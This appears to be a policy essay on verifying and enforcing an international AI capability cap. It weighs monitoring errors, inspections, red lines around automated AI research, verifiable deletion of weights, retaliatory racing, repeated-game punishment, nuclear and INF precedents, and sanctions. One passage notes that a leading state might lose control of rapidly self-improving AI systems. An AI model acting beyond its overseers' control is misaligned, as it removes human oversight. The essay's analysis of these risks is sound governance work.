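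Reducing missed breakouts tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a state is attempting a breakout this year. A sensitive monitoring system flags 90 percent of breakouts, but gives a false alarm in 10 percent of years without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a breakout is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32 percent, so about two alarms in three are false. A system that requires stronger evidence might flag only 60 percent of breakouts and give a false alarm in 1 percent of years without one. About three in four of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss two breakouts in five.

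The rival can reduce both errors by waiting for more information, but waiting uses up the time it has to respond. In the slow example it has seven months to spare, which is enough time to check, but in the fast example it has none. Arnold expects a frightened government in this position to consider attacking on weak evidence, so a false alarm could start a war.

The watched state might spread false information to look less advanced than it is, and it will try to catch the spies. It also can't easily tell whether they want to monitor its progress or steal its methods. The spies would have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories working on the most advanced models in the United States alone, some of them spread over several sites.

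Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence and not particular to their proposal. That seems fair, but it doesn't make the alarms more accurate. A formal cap would have the same errors unless it came with inspections.

### Why inspections are hard to agree on

In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, and they could also use the visit to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that neither came from a technical expert. The negotiators never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty signed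 later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

Daley relies on a theory by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. States need to see enough of a rival's activities to be confident that it is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If, on a scale of access from 0 to 10, one side needs at least a 6 to feel sure and the other can safely allow no more than a 4, they can't make a deal, even if both would prefer one to racing.

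Technology could help by reducing the access that inspectors need. Daley describes chips that would use cryptography to show how much computing they had done without revealing the training method. But he thinks that solving one problem can make another worse. Better AI analysis would let inspectors catch more cheating from the same records, so they would need less access. It would also let them work out more of the secrets in those records, which would reduce the access that the inspected party could safely allow.

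He tests this on a deal weaker than a capability cap, in which the United States and China would only have to declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check the records. Even this deal requires each country to value advance warning of the other's runs more than the chance to surprise the other with its own. A country that was ahead and expected to stay ahead would have little reason to join.

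American companies already face the same trade-off. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. When OpenAI published its pretraining loss in November, its chief scientist admitted that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Two rival governments would presumably withhold more than these companies did.

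### The dispute over red lines

Hendrycks has proposed intelligence recursion as a red line, which would be crossed when a fleet of thousands of AI systems was doing fully automated research. He thinks the recursion would probably take months and that rivals could see and disrupt it.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. Once such systems are running, very little separates acceptable use, such as writing software, from use as a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Rivals would have to notice and react at a speed he considers practically unattainable. He also thinks the line is too vague, because a model built to be excellent at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not anyone intended it.

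Abecassis also objects that the argument for transparency is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state can use the threat of sabotage to make a rival accept inspections, but the state needs those inspections to know whether the rival has crossed the line that would justify the sabotage. Abecassis sees no way around this except to threaten things that have no clear link to dangerous AI, which amounts to blackmail. He would prefer earlier lines that outsiders can see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers, though he accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

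Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving plenty of time to disrupt it. In the fast example, where the rival needs three and a half months, it would have time to disrupt a six-month recursion, but a three-week one would be over before the spy had reported. If a recursion does prove too fast, they say, states could use the same monitoring to enforce earlier lines.

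They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the US power grid. Courts apply vague words like "reasonable" every day. Governments can clarify a vague line by talking to each other, and if talking fails, an early act of sabotage will make the line clear.

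The comparison with the power grid is limited because it can be unclear whether a breach involving automated research has happened at all. When a cyberattack blacks out half a country, everybody knows that something has happened, and the only doubt is how the victim will respond. Vagueness may make a violator more careful, but it doesn't help the rival recognise the breach, and the rival must still persuade itself and its allies that it is time to respond.

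### How fast AI research moved in 2026

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and including models from other laboratories lowers it to 1.4 times. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

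A doubling would matter even to the slow breakout. Construction would still take 12 months, but if the violator's research went twice as fast, the second year would shrink to six months. The rival, which needs 17 months, would have one month to spare instead of seven. At 2.9 times it would be almost a month too late, while at 1.4 times it would keep a margin of about three and a half months. (These figures assume that all of the second year speeds up equally, which is generous to the violator.)

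Some people doubt that AI's help explains the acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling that year, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused it. Anthropic may have had the same one-time shift a year later. If so, it would be a mistake to expect the pace to keep doubling.

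OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a sharper change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This change, too, could have a mundane cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, two broader measures of capability show no such break, and METR has offered only a hypothesis about the mismatch.

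The evidence does not settle the argument about speed. It shows no progress as fast as recursive self-improvement over days or weeks, and people were still in charge. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It published a follow-up in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents now completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference.

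Abecassis has much the stronger argument on vagueness. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same document that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic had all the data and METR, a friendly evaluator, had much of it, yet neither could clearly say which side of a line the company was on, and a foreign intelligence service would know far less.

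Anyone who looks only at released models might miss the acceleration altogether. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on that evidence, one can still argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from a single jump. The speed-up becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

Full automation, the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, is a more distinct event than a doubling of speed. But OpenAI's uneven results suggest that machines will take over some parts of the work years before others, and Anthropic's acceleration happened entirely below that line. Limits on chips and large clusters would give a rival more time to respond and physical evidence it could photograph, but they would have to change every year or two as algorithms improved.

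### Why a finished model is hard to undo

The best time to stop a dangerous model is during training, because training ties up a large and fairly visible set of chips. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once the model exists, a rival that wants to prevent its use has to worry about every small cluster in the country.

Copying the weights takes very little effort. The largest openly released models are about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would cross a 10-gigabit connection in less than 15 minutes. Ordinary training also produces many copies, since developers spread the model over many machines and save it repeatedly. Even tamper-proof logs of all this would not catch every copy, because someone could recover the weights from physical traces that the chips give off while running. This would be much easier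 for the developer, which has the machines in its own building, than for an outside thief.

A violator that gave in and deleted every copy of its model would therefore have no way to prove it. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. The Soviet Union could end the dispute over its radar at Krasnoyarsk by tearing it down where the Americans could see. When a state deletes a model, however, its rival still has reason to keep up the pressure in case a copy survives, so the violator has less reason to delete it in the first place.

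Barnett's minimum response to a finished model is to monitor what the developer runs on its chips and to keep watching for stolen or smuggled copies. Even this may start after a copy has already been taken. Barnett and Scher warn that if the model can do AI research, the next breakout could take very little time, even with little compute.

The deadline for a response may therefore be the end of the training run, well before the end of the breakout. In the slow example, the rival's response took effect in month 17, well ahead of month 24. But if the violator finished its data center in month 12 and trained the model for four months, the weights would exist in month 16, a month before the response took effect.

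## Answering in kind by leaving the cap

If a forbidden model already exists by the time a rival can respond, the rival can still build one too, entirely on its own territory and without missiles, hackers or help from allies. But racing in return doesn't stop the violator's project. At best it shortens the violator's time alone in the lead, and it deters a breach only if the violator minds its rival catching up.

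### How quickly a state could restart

A state that has kept to the cap needs chips, models, researchers and legal authority before it can race again.

Getting working chips might be the easy part of leaving the cap. Under the MIRI draft, chips would keep running approved models in monitored data centers, so a government that expelled the inspectors would have working hardware the same day. Barnett describes a harsher fallback for when nobody trusts the monitoring, in which states switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors check. A data center that had been shut down for two years would presumably take a while to restart.

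Storing a model costs little. A developer that has saved its last legal model, with the code and training data, can continue from that model without starting over.

Researchers are harder to keep in reserve. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on AI research, and researchers who can't do their work will find other work. John F. Kennedy's administration faced the same problem after the Soviet Union broke a pause in nuclear testing in 1961. In a broadcast address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that top scientists would not go on preparing an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories could not stand by until another country broke an agreement. His officials had studied keeping them on standby and found it "impossible of execution".

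The government would also have to suspend its own laws against large training runs and withdraw from the agreement. Arms control treaties usually require three or six months' notice of withdrawal, which a state that cheats in secret does not give.

No state has shut down a leading AI program and started it again, so any estimate of how long a restart would take is a guess. The table compares a one-month restart with a nine-month restart in each of the two hypothetical breakouts from the previous section. In the slow breakout, the violator spends a year building a secret data center. The rival doesn't need to build one because it still has its declared data centers.

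| | Slow breakout | Fast breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Violator finishes | month 24 | month 3 |
| Rival decides to match | month 11 | month 2.5 |
| Rival's work after restarting | 12 months | 3 months |
| Violator's time alone, one-month restart | none | 3.5 months |
| Violator's time alone, nine-month restart | 8 months | 11.5 months |

A well-prepared rival could catch up in the slow case. In the fast case it would be late even if it prepared, but preparation would still make a large difference. Barnett cites rates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At those rates, a lead of 3.5 months is like having 1.4 to 3.3 times as much compute, and a lead of 11.5 months is like having 2.9 to about 50 times as much.

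Whatever helps a state restart quickly also helps it cheat. Spare chips, saved models and a research team on retainer could be insurance or the first stage of a breakout, and a rival has no good way to tell which. If both sides stay ready to race, each has less time to respond if the other starts.

### Punishment in a repeated game

Each side's choice to keep or break the cap resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. The values below come from *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989). The first number in each cell is State A's payoff for a year, and the second is State B's.

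| | B keeps to the cap | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A races | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both states would race if the game lasted one year, but if it continues indefinitely, the threat of future racing can keep them to the cap. Suppose each state values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's, and both promise to race forever after any breach. A violator then gets 3 in the year of the breach and 0 every year after, while a state that complies gets 2 every year. A state gains nothing by cheating if δ is at least 1/3, so the states need very little patience. The threat also passes Selten's test, since neither state would gain by stopping alone once both expected a race.

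Farrell and Maskin found this hard to believe, because the two states can talk. After a breach, each faces 0 a year forever when both could have 2. One of them will surely propose that they overlook the breach. If they thought the cap was workable before, a single breach is no reason to change their minds. A state that foresees this will breach the cap, take its 3, apologize and go back to 2.

A milder rule is tit-for-tat, in which each state does whatever the other did the year before. After one breach, the injured state races for a year while the violator complies, and they swap roles every year after that. Each gets 3 and −1 in alternate years, an average of 1, while the injured state would get 2 a year by forgiving the breach. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat deters only if δ is at least 1/3, but the injured state prefers to forgive whenever δ is above 1/3. It will therefore want to drop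 the punishment in practically every case where the threat would deter a breach.

Farrell and Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if the two sides would never both prefer to jump to a different part of it. They achieve this by making the punishment pleasant for the injured side. The violator goes back to complying while the injured state races alone for a time, and then both return to the cap. In a one-year penance, the violator gets −1 instead of 2, so it loses 3, more than the 1 it gained by cheating. The injured state gets 3 that year, more than the cap gives it, so it has no wish to let the violator off. The violator accepts because refusing would only start the penance again. According to *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989), nearly every two-player game has an efficient arrangement that meets this test, provided the game repeats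 forever and the players are patient enough.

Under a capability cap, the violator would have to halt its own runs and accept inspectors while the injured state trained a model to match the forbidden one. The terms of the original deal would matter too. In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two companies that compete on price can keep up an efficient cartel only if each gets almost a third of the profits, because a company with less has too little to lose. A cap that froze one country far behind the other might fail for the same reason.

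The penance works only if the injured state wants to race alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that it would. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. They start from the usual ranking, where racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0. They then lower racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance, and a mutual race to 1, because of the dangers. The numbers are meant only to show the order of preference. In the revised order, the injured state gains no more from racing alone than from restoring the cap. If it fears the technology more than this ranking assumes, it loses by racing alone and will agree to restore the cap at once. A reckless violator facing a frightened rival could therefore get away with a breach.

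The bigger problem is that the game may not repeat. Suppose a breach has some chance of giving the violator a permanent lead, worth 3 a year. With Farrell and Maskin's payoffs and a δ of 0.9, the threat of a permanent race deters a breach only if that chance is below 63 percent, and the threat of a one-year penance only if it is below about 15 percent. A ten-year penance would deter almost as well as a permanent race, and the violator would still barely prefer serving it to racing on. But somebody would then be building AI beyond the cap for ten years, which the cap was meant to prevent.

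### Easy to believe, but not much of a deterrent

Most governments would race if they knew a rival was racing. In both of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's rankings, a mutual race ranks above being left behind. Matching also carries less risk of immediate war than bombing a data center, and companies that had lost money under the cap would welcome it. Saying in advance that it would match a rival is therefore closer to what Schelling calls a warning than to a threat, because the government would want to do it anyway.

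The exception is a government that joined the cap because it thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone, since it would struggle to threaten credibly to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a state should race if its rival is certain to, partly because human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the restraint on others. That is plausible for sanctions or sabotage, but the same worry makes a threat to race less believable.

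The threat may also fail because the violator doesn't mind it. Racing in return is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, so the violator loses little beyond the benefits of the cap. A violator who expects to stay ahead loses hardly anything, and would probably have been happy without a cap. A state that expected to lose an open race has more to fear, so the threat works best against the weaker competitor.

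If a state carries out its threat to leave the cap, the danger the cap was meant to prevent returns, now with two projects instead of one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers get half as long to study each generation of AI before the next arrives. Tests that show a model is dangerous also become less useful to both governments, since neither feels able to stop. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage says AI companies already cut corners on safety under commercial pressure, and he expects the consequences to get worse as the systems improve. Sarah Kreps takes the less common view that a fast, transparent race might be safer than a slow one because states would spend less time guessing at each other's abilities, but a race that began with a secret breach would not be very transparent at first.

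The counterargument is that matching a violator promptly denies it a monopoly. Being one generation behind may be tolerable even if being fifteen behind would be fatal. The state in second place can also train on the leader's outputs or steal its weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at two or three on a scale where five means safe from the most capable governments. A violator that expects rivals to catch up within months has less reason to take the risk.

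The value of matching a breach depends on how quickly a lead becomes decisive. James Fearon, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could hide or disperse its weapons and the invader could not be confident of disarming it. If Fearon is right, the injured state could take its time and might not need to race at all. At the other extreme, AI that rapidly improved itself could turn a lead of weeks into dominance before anyone else had restarted development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a leader in that position might well lose control of its own systems. Matching is most useful between these extremes, when a lead of a year would be dangerous but a lead of three months would not.

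### The return to nuclear testing in 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The pause was voluntary and nobody inspected it. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, counts it as a partial success that later failed. On September 1, 1961, after months of secret preparation, the Soviet Union began a series of 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest bomb ever exploded.

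Kennedy, in *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests*, had already blamed Moscow and recalled the American ambassador from the talks in Geneva. His other steps took much longer:

| Date | American response | Days after the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| September 5, 1961 | Kennedy authorizes underground tests | 4 |
| September 15 | First underground test, in Nevada | 14 |
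| October 10 | Kennedy approves atmospheric testing in principle | 39 |
| November 2 | He announces the preparations | 62 |
| March 2, 1962 | He orders the atmospheric series | 182 |
| April 25 | First atmospheric test, in the Pacific | 236 |

Air Force Magazine (2012) is the source for the October decision. The American response within two weeks was less impressive than it looks, because the first test was small. By then the Soviet Union had carried out at least ten tests, three of them in the megaton range, according to the announcement kept by the American Presidency Project. American planning had also begun before the breach. In June the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department were both preparing to resume testing, though the Commission assumed that Kennedy would announce the preparations and the Defense Department assumed that he wouldn't.

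The atmospheric tests were slow because the United States had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure after 1958, as Ogle describes in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). In June 1962, after testing had resumed, controllers lost track of a rocket carrying a live warhead and had to destroy it. Later that month another rocket blew up 59 seconds after launch and dropped debris on its launch island. A state that restarts an AI program after several years should probably also expect failures before it regains its earlier capability.

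Kennedy could delay because the Soviet lead would take time to have a military effect. American intelligence analysts judged in September that new designs were very unlikely to affect Soviet military strength within months, according to the US State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). Kennedy said the following March that the tests had not given the Soviet Union superiority. They had given Soviet laboratories data to work on for two or three years, and he was more worried about the next series of tests.

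The prospect of American tests had not deterred the Soviet Union from resuming its own. Nikita Khrushchev had said in 1960 that if any country broke the moratorium, others would be "forced to take the same road". He expected the United States to respond with its own tests and went ahead anyway. By July 1961, Ogle reports, he was telling an American envoy that his scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb and that the Berlin crisis had strengthened their case.

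What followed illustrates the renegotiation problem fairly well. In an address released by the White House in March 1962, Kennedy offered to cancel the American atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union signed an inspected test ban before they began in late April. The Soviet Union would have kept the results of its 45 tests and escaped the main part of the response. It didn't accept, and the American tests went ahead. *Kennedy Prefers Treaty To Tests*, on Papers Past, shows that Kennedy expected the Soviet Union to answer with more tests. He called that very risky for humanity in the long run, but thought it riskier not to test. The Soviet Union started another series in August, as he had expected.

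A cap that collapses may still come back, perhaps in a narrower form. In January 1963, Kennedy postponed further underground tests during new talks, but he stayed ready to resume them and refused another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August, less than two years after the breach. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects documents covering the whole path from the moratorium to the treaty.

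The American military concluded that it had to stay ready to resume nuclear testing. Steeves (2020), in *Ready, Set, Getting to Go*, explains that the Joint Chiefs of Staff made this ability a condition of their support for later test treaties. A directive Bill Clinton signed in 1993 requires the country to be able to test again within two to three years. Despite this order, Steeves doubted by 2020 that it still could, because experienced people had left, equipment had decayed and Las Vegas had grown toward the Nevada test site.

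An AI restart might go better than this, since under a cap that allowed existing models, the chips would stay in daily use and many of the engineers would stay at work. But a finished AI model is immediately useful and can help build the next one, whereas a bomb takes years to deploy after a successful test. Kennedy could also be sure there had been a breach, because nuclear explosions in the atmosphere are easy to detect.

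### The end of the INF Treaty in 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, after raising the matter privately the year before. Russia repeatedly denied the accusation.

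The United States stayed in the treaty for another five years. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the country would leave, and in December his government gave Russia 60 days to comply. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the required six months' notice. The treaty ended on August 2, and on August 18 the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that would have violated it.

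Almost all of the delay came before the decision to leave. The test came only 16 days after the US left the treaty because the Pentagon adapted an existing naval missile and had begun research while still bound by the treaty. A usable weapon took until late 2022, when the US Army received its first battery of new launchers. A state could likewise announce a large training run soon after leaving an AI cap and still be years from matching the violator's systems.

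Withdrawal didn't bring Russia back into compliance. By American accounts, Russia had already deployed the missile, and the end of the treaty left it free to build more. American officials also wanted to leave because China, which had never joined the treaty, had a large arsenal of such missiles. That made the threat to withdraw more believable, but it gave Russia less reason to think that compliance would save the treaty. A threat to leave a cap deters breaches only if the other side believes that its compliance would persuade the threatening country to stay. Two countries that capped their own AI while a third caught up would have the same problem.

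The comparison with AI is weakest on time. The United States could later undo any advantage Russia gained from a few battalions of cruise missiles, so five years of argument did limited harm. In the fast breakout, the rival decides to match the violator in the middle of the third month. If it then had to give six months' notice, it could not start its own program until five and a half months after the violator had finished. A cap would have to let the injured state suspend its obligations at once, even though a state looking for an excuse to leave could use the same clause.

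## Sanctions and export cutoffs

A state that doesn't want to join a race can instead try to slow the violator by cutting off what its AI project needs to buy. An export cutoff withholds particular goods, such as chips. Sanctions are economic penalties meant to make a government change its policy, and they can target industries unrelated to AI, such as banking or car exports. Both are less likely than bombing to start a war. Their main weakness is that they take time to work, and a data center that already has its chips needs very little from abroad.

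### What a rival could cut off

The timings in this table are rough judgments, and they assume that every supplier cooperates.

| What the rival withholds | Who controls the supply | When the project would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and other American designers; TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips | From the next delivery, so weeks to months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | When stockpiles run out, perhaps after some months |
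| Chipmaking machines | ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, three large American companies | One to several years, since existing factories keep producing |
| Spare parts and servicing | The same machine makers | Weeks to months, as machines break down |
| Cloud access | The companies that own the data centers | The same day |
| Finance | Banks, investors and the US Treasury | Days for foreign loans, much later if the state pays |
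| Trade at large | Every government that trades with the violator | Months or years, across the whole economy |

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Without this memory, a fast chip is idle much of the time. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and it has never shipped one to China.

Sanctions and export cutoffs don't switch off chips that the violator already has. Chips can run without the manufacturer's approval, and Nvidia says its chips contain no remote off switch. Without replacements, the fleet will shrink as chips fail, but slowly. If 5 percent failed each year, 86 percent would still work after three years.

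Cloud access is the exception, because the owner of a data center can lock out a customer immediately. But this works only against a violator that rents computing power abroad, and a government planning a breach is unlikely to run its most important project in a foreign company's data center.

Nearly all the suppliers in the table are American or in countries friendly to the United States. If the United States broke the cap, China couldn't cut off its chip supply and would have to retaliate by restricting minerals and access to the Chinese market.

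The two hypothetical breakouts from earlier sections show how much the delay matters. Suppose imports would double the violator's compute every year, and a perfect cutoff begins as soon as the rival decides on it.

| | Slow breakout | Fast breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff begins | month 11 | month 2.5 |
| Breakout ends | month 24 | month 3 |
| Time for the cutoff to work | 13 months | 2 weeks |
| Violator's compute at the end, compared with no cutoff | 47 percent | 97 percent |

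An export cutoff is less effective than even the slow case suggests. The violator finishes its secret data center in month 12, so it has probably received most of the chips by month 11.

The deterrence model can use these figures if losing a share of the compute means losing the same share of the gain. With a gain of 100 and a 90 percent chance each of detection and retaliation, deterrence would require the violator's added cost to be above 71 in the slow case and above 120 in the fast one. A chip cutoff against a fast breakout therefore works almost entirely as punishment. The punisher's side looks better because the risk of war is lower. Suppose sanctions cost the punisher 15 in lost trade and bring a 0.5 percent risk of a war that would cost it 1,000. It would act if the sanctions prevented at least a quarter of the harm, which they do only in the slow case.

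### The record of sanctions

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 sanctions episodes between 1914 and 2000. They split these into 204 observations because some episodes had several targets, goals or phases. They rated each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the state imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two ratings and counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so both ratings had to be at least 3. If the target gave in completely but mainly for other reasons, the product was 4 × 2 = 8, which counted as a failure.

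| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy changes | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy changes | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

A demand to give up a national AI project would belong near the bottom of the table, where the success rate is about 30 percent. Several other findings suggest that sanctions between great powers are less likely to work. Sanctions succeeded 46 percent of the time when the two countries had been on cordial terms and 19 percent when they had been hostile. They succeeded 47 percent of the time against democracies and 28 percent against autocracies. The median sender's economy was about 105 times as large as the target's, whereas the American economy is less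 than twice as large as China's at market exchange rates. Hufbauer and colleagues warn against expecting as much from sanctions on large targets that are "strong, stable, hostile, and autocratic".

Successful sanctions also cost their targets more than failed ones did, an average of 3.3 percent of national income compared with 1.6 percent, leaving out Iraq, an extreme case. For an economy of China's size, about $19 trillion in 2025, 3.3 percent is more than $600 billion. A government that expected AI to bring it lasting dominance might well accept even a loss that large.

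Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, thought a third was far too high. He reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the book and accepted only five, which gives a success rate of about 4 percent. He judged that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others, that there was no evidence the target had made the demanded concession in eight, that six weren't economic sanctions, and that three were too unclear to count.

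Much of this disagreement is about how to count cases that also involved force. Hufbauer and colleagues give sanctions credit for helping, while Pape wants to know what they achieve alone. The later edition gives him some support. It counts only nine successes against hostile targets, and seven of those involved military action or the threat of it, including four from the Second World War.

Pape uses "sanctions" only for attempts to change a government's political behavior by making its people poorer. A strategic embargo denies an adversary particular goods to hold back its military, whether or not the adversary's political behavior changes. A chip cutoff is mostly a strategic embargo, so the 4 percent figure doesn't apply to it. A better measure of its success is how much compute the violator loses.

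But Pape's reasons for expecting sanctions to fail do apply here. Nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, and modern governments are good at finding substitutes. A government can also shift the burden onto people with little power, which here might mean keeping chips for the national AI project and taking them from everyone else.

### Why successful threats leave little trace

Both counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments imposed, not ones they only threatened. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that this leaves out most of the successes. A target that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has reason to do so before they begin, so the governments that end up under sanctions are mostly stubborn ones.

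Suppose a state threatens to sanction 100 governments, of which 60 would give in to sanctions and 40 never would. Of the 60, 40 believe the threat and give in at once, while the other 20 wait to see whether it is a bluff. The state then sanctions the remaining 60 governments, and 20 of them give in. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of 33 percent, although the policy as a whole worked in 60 percent of cases.

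Historians are also unlikely to find the missing cases, because a government that backs down wants to hide its retreat, and the government that threatened it may not want to embarrass an ally. Drezner notes that the earlier edition of the Hufbauer data had only five cases that ended at the threat stage.

Drezner studied American disputes over trade barriers, labor standards and the environment because the law requires officials to make their threats openly in such cases. Of 195 disputes, 135 ended without sanctions, and the target made significant concessions in two-thirds of those. When the United States imposed sanctions, the target did so in 42 percent of cases. These disputes were about things like fishing methods, so the rates themselves are probably a poor guide to AI. But Drezner argues that threats should also work more often than imposed sanctions in security disputes, even if both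 work less often than they did here.

A much larger collection, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, includes threats of every kind. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes 1,412 cases, nearly half of them purely about trade. The sender only threatened sanctions in 567 cases and imposed them in 845. If negotiated settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, threats alone succeeded in 262 cases (46 percent), while imposed sanctions succeeded in 314 (37 percent).

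The 46 percent figure overstates the chance that a threat will work, because threats that failed and led to sanctions are counted with the sanctions cases instead. If all 1,412 cases had started with a threat, only 19 percent of threats would have succeeded before sanctions began, so the true figure lies somewhere between 19 and 46 percent. The overall success rate is 27 percent if only a target that gives in counts as a success, and 56 percent if negotiated settlements also count and unknown outcomes are left out. On the stricter definition, among cases with a known outcome, joint sanctions by several countries succeeded 51 percent of the time and sanctions by a single country 31 percent.

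Later work has raised doubts about the explanation. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021), by two of the people behind the dataset, tested whether governments bargain as the theory assumes. Threats should work better, for example, when carrying them out would cost the sender little. The paper found no support for this or its other predictions, and concluded that senders and targets seemed to take very little notice of each other. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues 2021), however, found that threats succeed more often when the sanctions would cost the target more. It also found that threats do better than imposed sanctions when the sender is a democracy and the two countries have close diplomatic ties. An American threat to China would meet the condition on democracy but not the one on diplomatic ties.

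If a threat of sanctions prevented a breach of a cap, it would probably leave no trace, because a government that had dropped a plan to cheat would have no reason to announce it.

### American chip controls since 2022

Four years of American chip controls show how cutoffs work between two great powers.

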